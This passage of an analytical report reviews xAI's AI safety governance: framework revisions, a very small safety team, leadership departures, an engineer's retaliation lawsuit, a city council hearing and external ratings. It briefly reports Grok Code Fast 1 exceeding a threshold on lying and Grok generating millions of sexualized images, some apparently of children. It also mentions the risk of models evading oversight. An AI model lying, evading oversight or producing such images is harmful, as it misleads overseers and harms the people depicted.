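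xAI also described reviews before a release, covering test results and how well the safeguards work. Before using a model extensively inside the company, it would review dangers such as the model evading oversight. These are sensible steps, though xAI did not identify the reviewers or give them power to stop anything.

xAI (2026) replaced this text with a version that took effect on June 30. It borrows much of its vocabulary from the EU Code and adds a fourth area of risk, harmful manipulation, to the earlier ones.

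| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owners | Reduce identified risks, watch for incidents, audit compliance | Reduce identified risks, watch for incidents |
| Checks on compliance | Periodic audits by risk owners | "Ongoing legal and compliance reviews" |
| Concerns from staff | Anonymous reports, with protection from retaliation | "Employee escalation", as one way of learning about incidents |
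| Numerical limits | One for biology and chemistry questions, one for lying | None |
| Condition for release | xAI balances various factors; benefits may outweigh a test result | xAI must determine that the risks are acceptable |
| Telling the authorities | May notify law enforcement | Will send the incident reports that the law requires |

The "Governance" section of the June framework is only two sentences long. In it, xAI states that it has internal structures designed to comply with the law and to ensure that it carries out the framework. It adds that its practices include the compliance reviews and managing risks throughout a model's life. The risk owners appear instead in the section on incident reporting.

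Dropping the self-audits may not be a loss, because lawyers and compliance staff are at least likely to be different people from the risk owners. But they may be better at checking whether xAI has met a legal deadline than at judging whether it ran a biology test properly. xAI also does not say who sees their findings.

The release rule is firmer than before. xAI "will only proceed" with developing or releasing a model if it finds the risks acceptable, and it commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year. But it no longer publishes the limits it uses. It refers to "risk tiers" without saying what they are, and describes the final decision as an overall judgment without saying who makes it. Outsiders could tell that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the limit on lying in 2025 by comparing two published numbers, which they could not do under the June text.

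xAI's promise of protection from retaliation disappeared as well. This matters less than it would have a year earlier, because SB 53 now forbids retaliation against staff who work on critical risks, and California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations of law. xAI's own promise was simpler, though. It covered any employee with a concern about departures from the framework, and nobody had to work out first whether the concern fell under a statute. The June text mentions anonymous reporting channels only as something that monitoring after a release "may include", and does not say that they are for staff.

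xAI gives no reasons for these changes in the framework itself. It could have published its justification elsewhere.

Regulators may have a fuller account of xAI's governance than the public has. Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their frameworks, and they may publish a summary where they need to protect sensitive information. However, xAI does not describe the June text as a summary, and the only documents it promises to send to authorities are incident reports. In December it had said that government agencies "may" receive unredacted versions of what it publishes.

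### Who worked on safety

Press accounts give a better idea of resources than any of the frameworks, though many rely on anonymous sources. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams. The xAI figure comes from two unnamed people, and neither Musk nor xAI answered the newspaper's request for comment.

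Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, has since given a similar figure on the record. He told the New York City Council that three of the company's 200 technical employees worked on safety training while he was there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. Kim is suing the company, and the two counts may not cover exactly the same work, but they are close enough that the team was probably very small.

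A team of two or three people would have struggled to do what xAI had promised. In 2025 it needed to finish the RMF, test several models and write up the results. Understaffing could explain why xAI missed its May deadline and had Grok 4 on the market for six weeks without a model card, although management could also have had other priorities.

In early December 2025, three senior employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behavior announced that they were leaving. The Post did not name them, but intelligibberish's blog post *When AI Safety Teams Quit* identifies them as Vincent Stark, Norman Mu and Alex Chen, and says all three announced their exits on X without giving reasons. Mu wrote in his farewell that he had led the safety team through the first RMF and the first model cards. So xAI had put someone in charge of this work, though its framework never named him. xAI had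 announced no successor by the time it published the December FAIF.

Weeks after these exits, a scandal broke over Grok's image tool, which people used to undress women in photographs. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors.

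These harms are mostly outside the Seoul pledge, which concerns catastrophes. But two anonymous sources told Siddiqui and colleagues that safety staff at X had found it hard to work out which team at xAI to contact with concerns. If that is right, roles and responsibilities at xAI were unclear even to colleagues who were trying to warn it. After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs and tried to expand its safety team.

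Two xAI co-founders announced their exits in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. Tony Wu, who had led the reasoning team, announced his on February 9. Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety, followed on February 10, thanking Musk and saying he would remain a friend of the team. Half of the twelve founders had now left. Musk attributed some of the recent departures to a reorganization meant to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

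Two former employees, both speaking anonymously, were much harsher. One said in The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* that "safety is a dead org at xAI". According to Futurism's *Safety Last*, the other told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and claimed that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as censorship.

"Zero" is surely an exaggeration, since xAI had published test results and had filters meant to block questions about biological and chemical weapons. The remark about a dead organization is more believable, because it came two months after three safety leaders left and in the same week as Ba's exit. But it describes the department as it was in February 2026, when xAI was already trying to hire.

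### Safety as everyone's job

Musk responded to the criticism by saying that safety was everyone's job, according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026), a news item on a cryptocurrency exchange's site.

This view has some merit. A separate safety team can end up writing reports that nobody reads while the engineers who train the model make the important decisions. With only two or three specialists, xAI also had little choice but to rely on other engineers for much of the safety work on Grok.

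But it is not enough by itself to keep the Seoul pledge. An engineer who discovers that a new model gives good advice on growing viruses needs to know who can delay the release, and being told that everyone is responsible doesn't help. Someone also needs paid time to run the tests when the rest of the company is rushing to launch. Commitment VI asks companies to assign roles and resources for these purposes. xAI seemed to accept this in its frameworks, since a risk owner is someone with a particular responsibility.

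xAI could expect every engineer to care about safety and still appoint a person for each major risk, with a budget and the authority to object. Musk's remark does not rule that out, but xAI has not publicly shown that it works this way.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Kim's case suggests that even a clearly assigned role may not be enough. On June 9, 2026, he sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court for retaliation and wrongful discharge. According to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says he joined xAI in 2024, soon rose to a leadership position and repeatedly complained that the company was neglecting safety. He alleges that Ba, his supervisor, rejected the safeguards he asked for, then fired him in September 2025 just before he was to present to company leaders on AI safety.

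In his suit, Kim is less critical of Musk than the former employees who spoke to The Verge were. Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba flouted those instructions. If a court accepts this, the executive in charge of safety was himself obstructing it, and xAI had nobody below Musk who could overrule him. An anonymous reporting channel to the board might have helped. xAI had promised anonymous reporting in the RMF only weeks before the dismissal, but had not said where reports would go. The promise also may not have covered Kim, who complained to his supervisors directly, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

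These remain one side's allegations. Kim has a financial interest in the case and now a public role in the debate, as president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Dan Hendrycks, who defended xAI's testing of Grok 4 while advising the company, co-founded the center. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the suit.

On October 16, the New York City Council questioned xAI about AI safety, having subpoenaed the company after it missed an earlier hearing. Kim testified that he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons, and that his boss had called AI safety work useless because AI "will kill us all anyway". Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, also reports that Kim claimed the company pressed him to bypass safety features.

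Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who manages government affairs for the company, testified under oath that she did not know about Kim's dismissal or his allegations. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, told reporters afterwards that she believed this was a lie, but offered no proof in the published accounts. Still, it is surprising that Castillo Madrid did not know, since the suit had made national news four months earlier. The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026) reported that Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the council's technology committee, complained that the company could not answer basic questions.

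The hearing did not resolve the lawsuit, which Kang places in Santa Clara County Superior Court without mentioning a ruling or settlement. Castillo Madrid said at the hearing that the company's safety team could investigate an image that Menin had just made with Grok, so the company claims to have a safety team. It is not publicly clear who leads the team, how many people it has or whether it also handles catastrophic risks.

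### A failing grade and a new promise

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, published in July, ranked xAI seventh of nine companies, down from fourth of eight, and lowered its overall grade from a D to an F. Its grade for governance and accountability also fell to an F, from a D in the winter. The index found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" and advised xAI to build a substantial one. It also found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

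The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the grades do not reflect the framework that took effect at the end of that month. The new framework might have helped xAI a little on release decisions and hurt it on thresholds. xAI's D for safety frameworks was one of its better grades.

Some of the fall may reflect xAI's failure to respond to the survey, which Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported. xAI had answered the previous one. It is reasonable not to give a company credit for a safety team it says nothing about, but a lack of published evidence does not prove that no team exists. Axios also notes that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The specific findings are easier to trust than the letter grades, since readers can see in xAI's own text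 that the link between thresholds and decisions is missing.

xAI's parent company has since made a more concrete promise. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that six companies, including SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported. The dates implement a voluntary accord signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors could start work before they have a common standard to apply.

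Anthropic and OpenAI accepted the same terms and already had safety staff, so SpaceX's agreement to form a team does not show that it lacked one. The auditor would be the bigger change for xAI, because none of the frameworks it published between February 2025 and June 2026 provides for an outsider to check whether the company follows its own rules.
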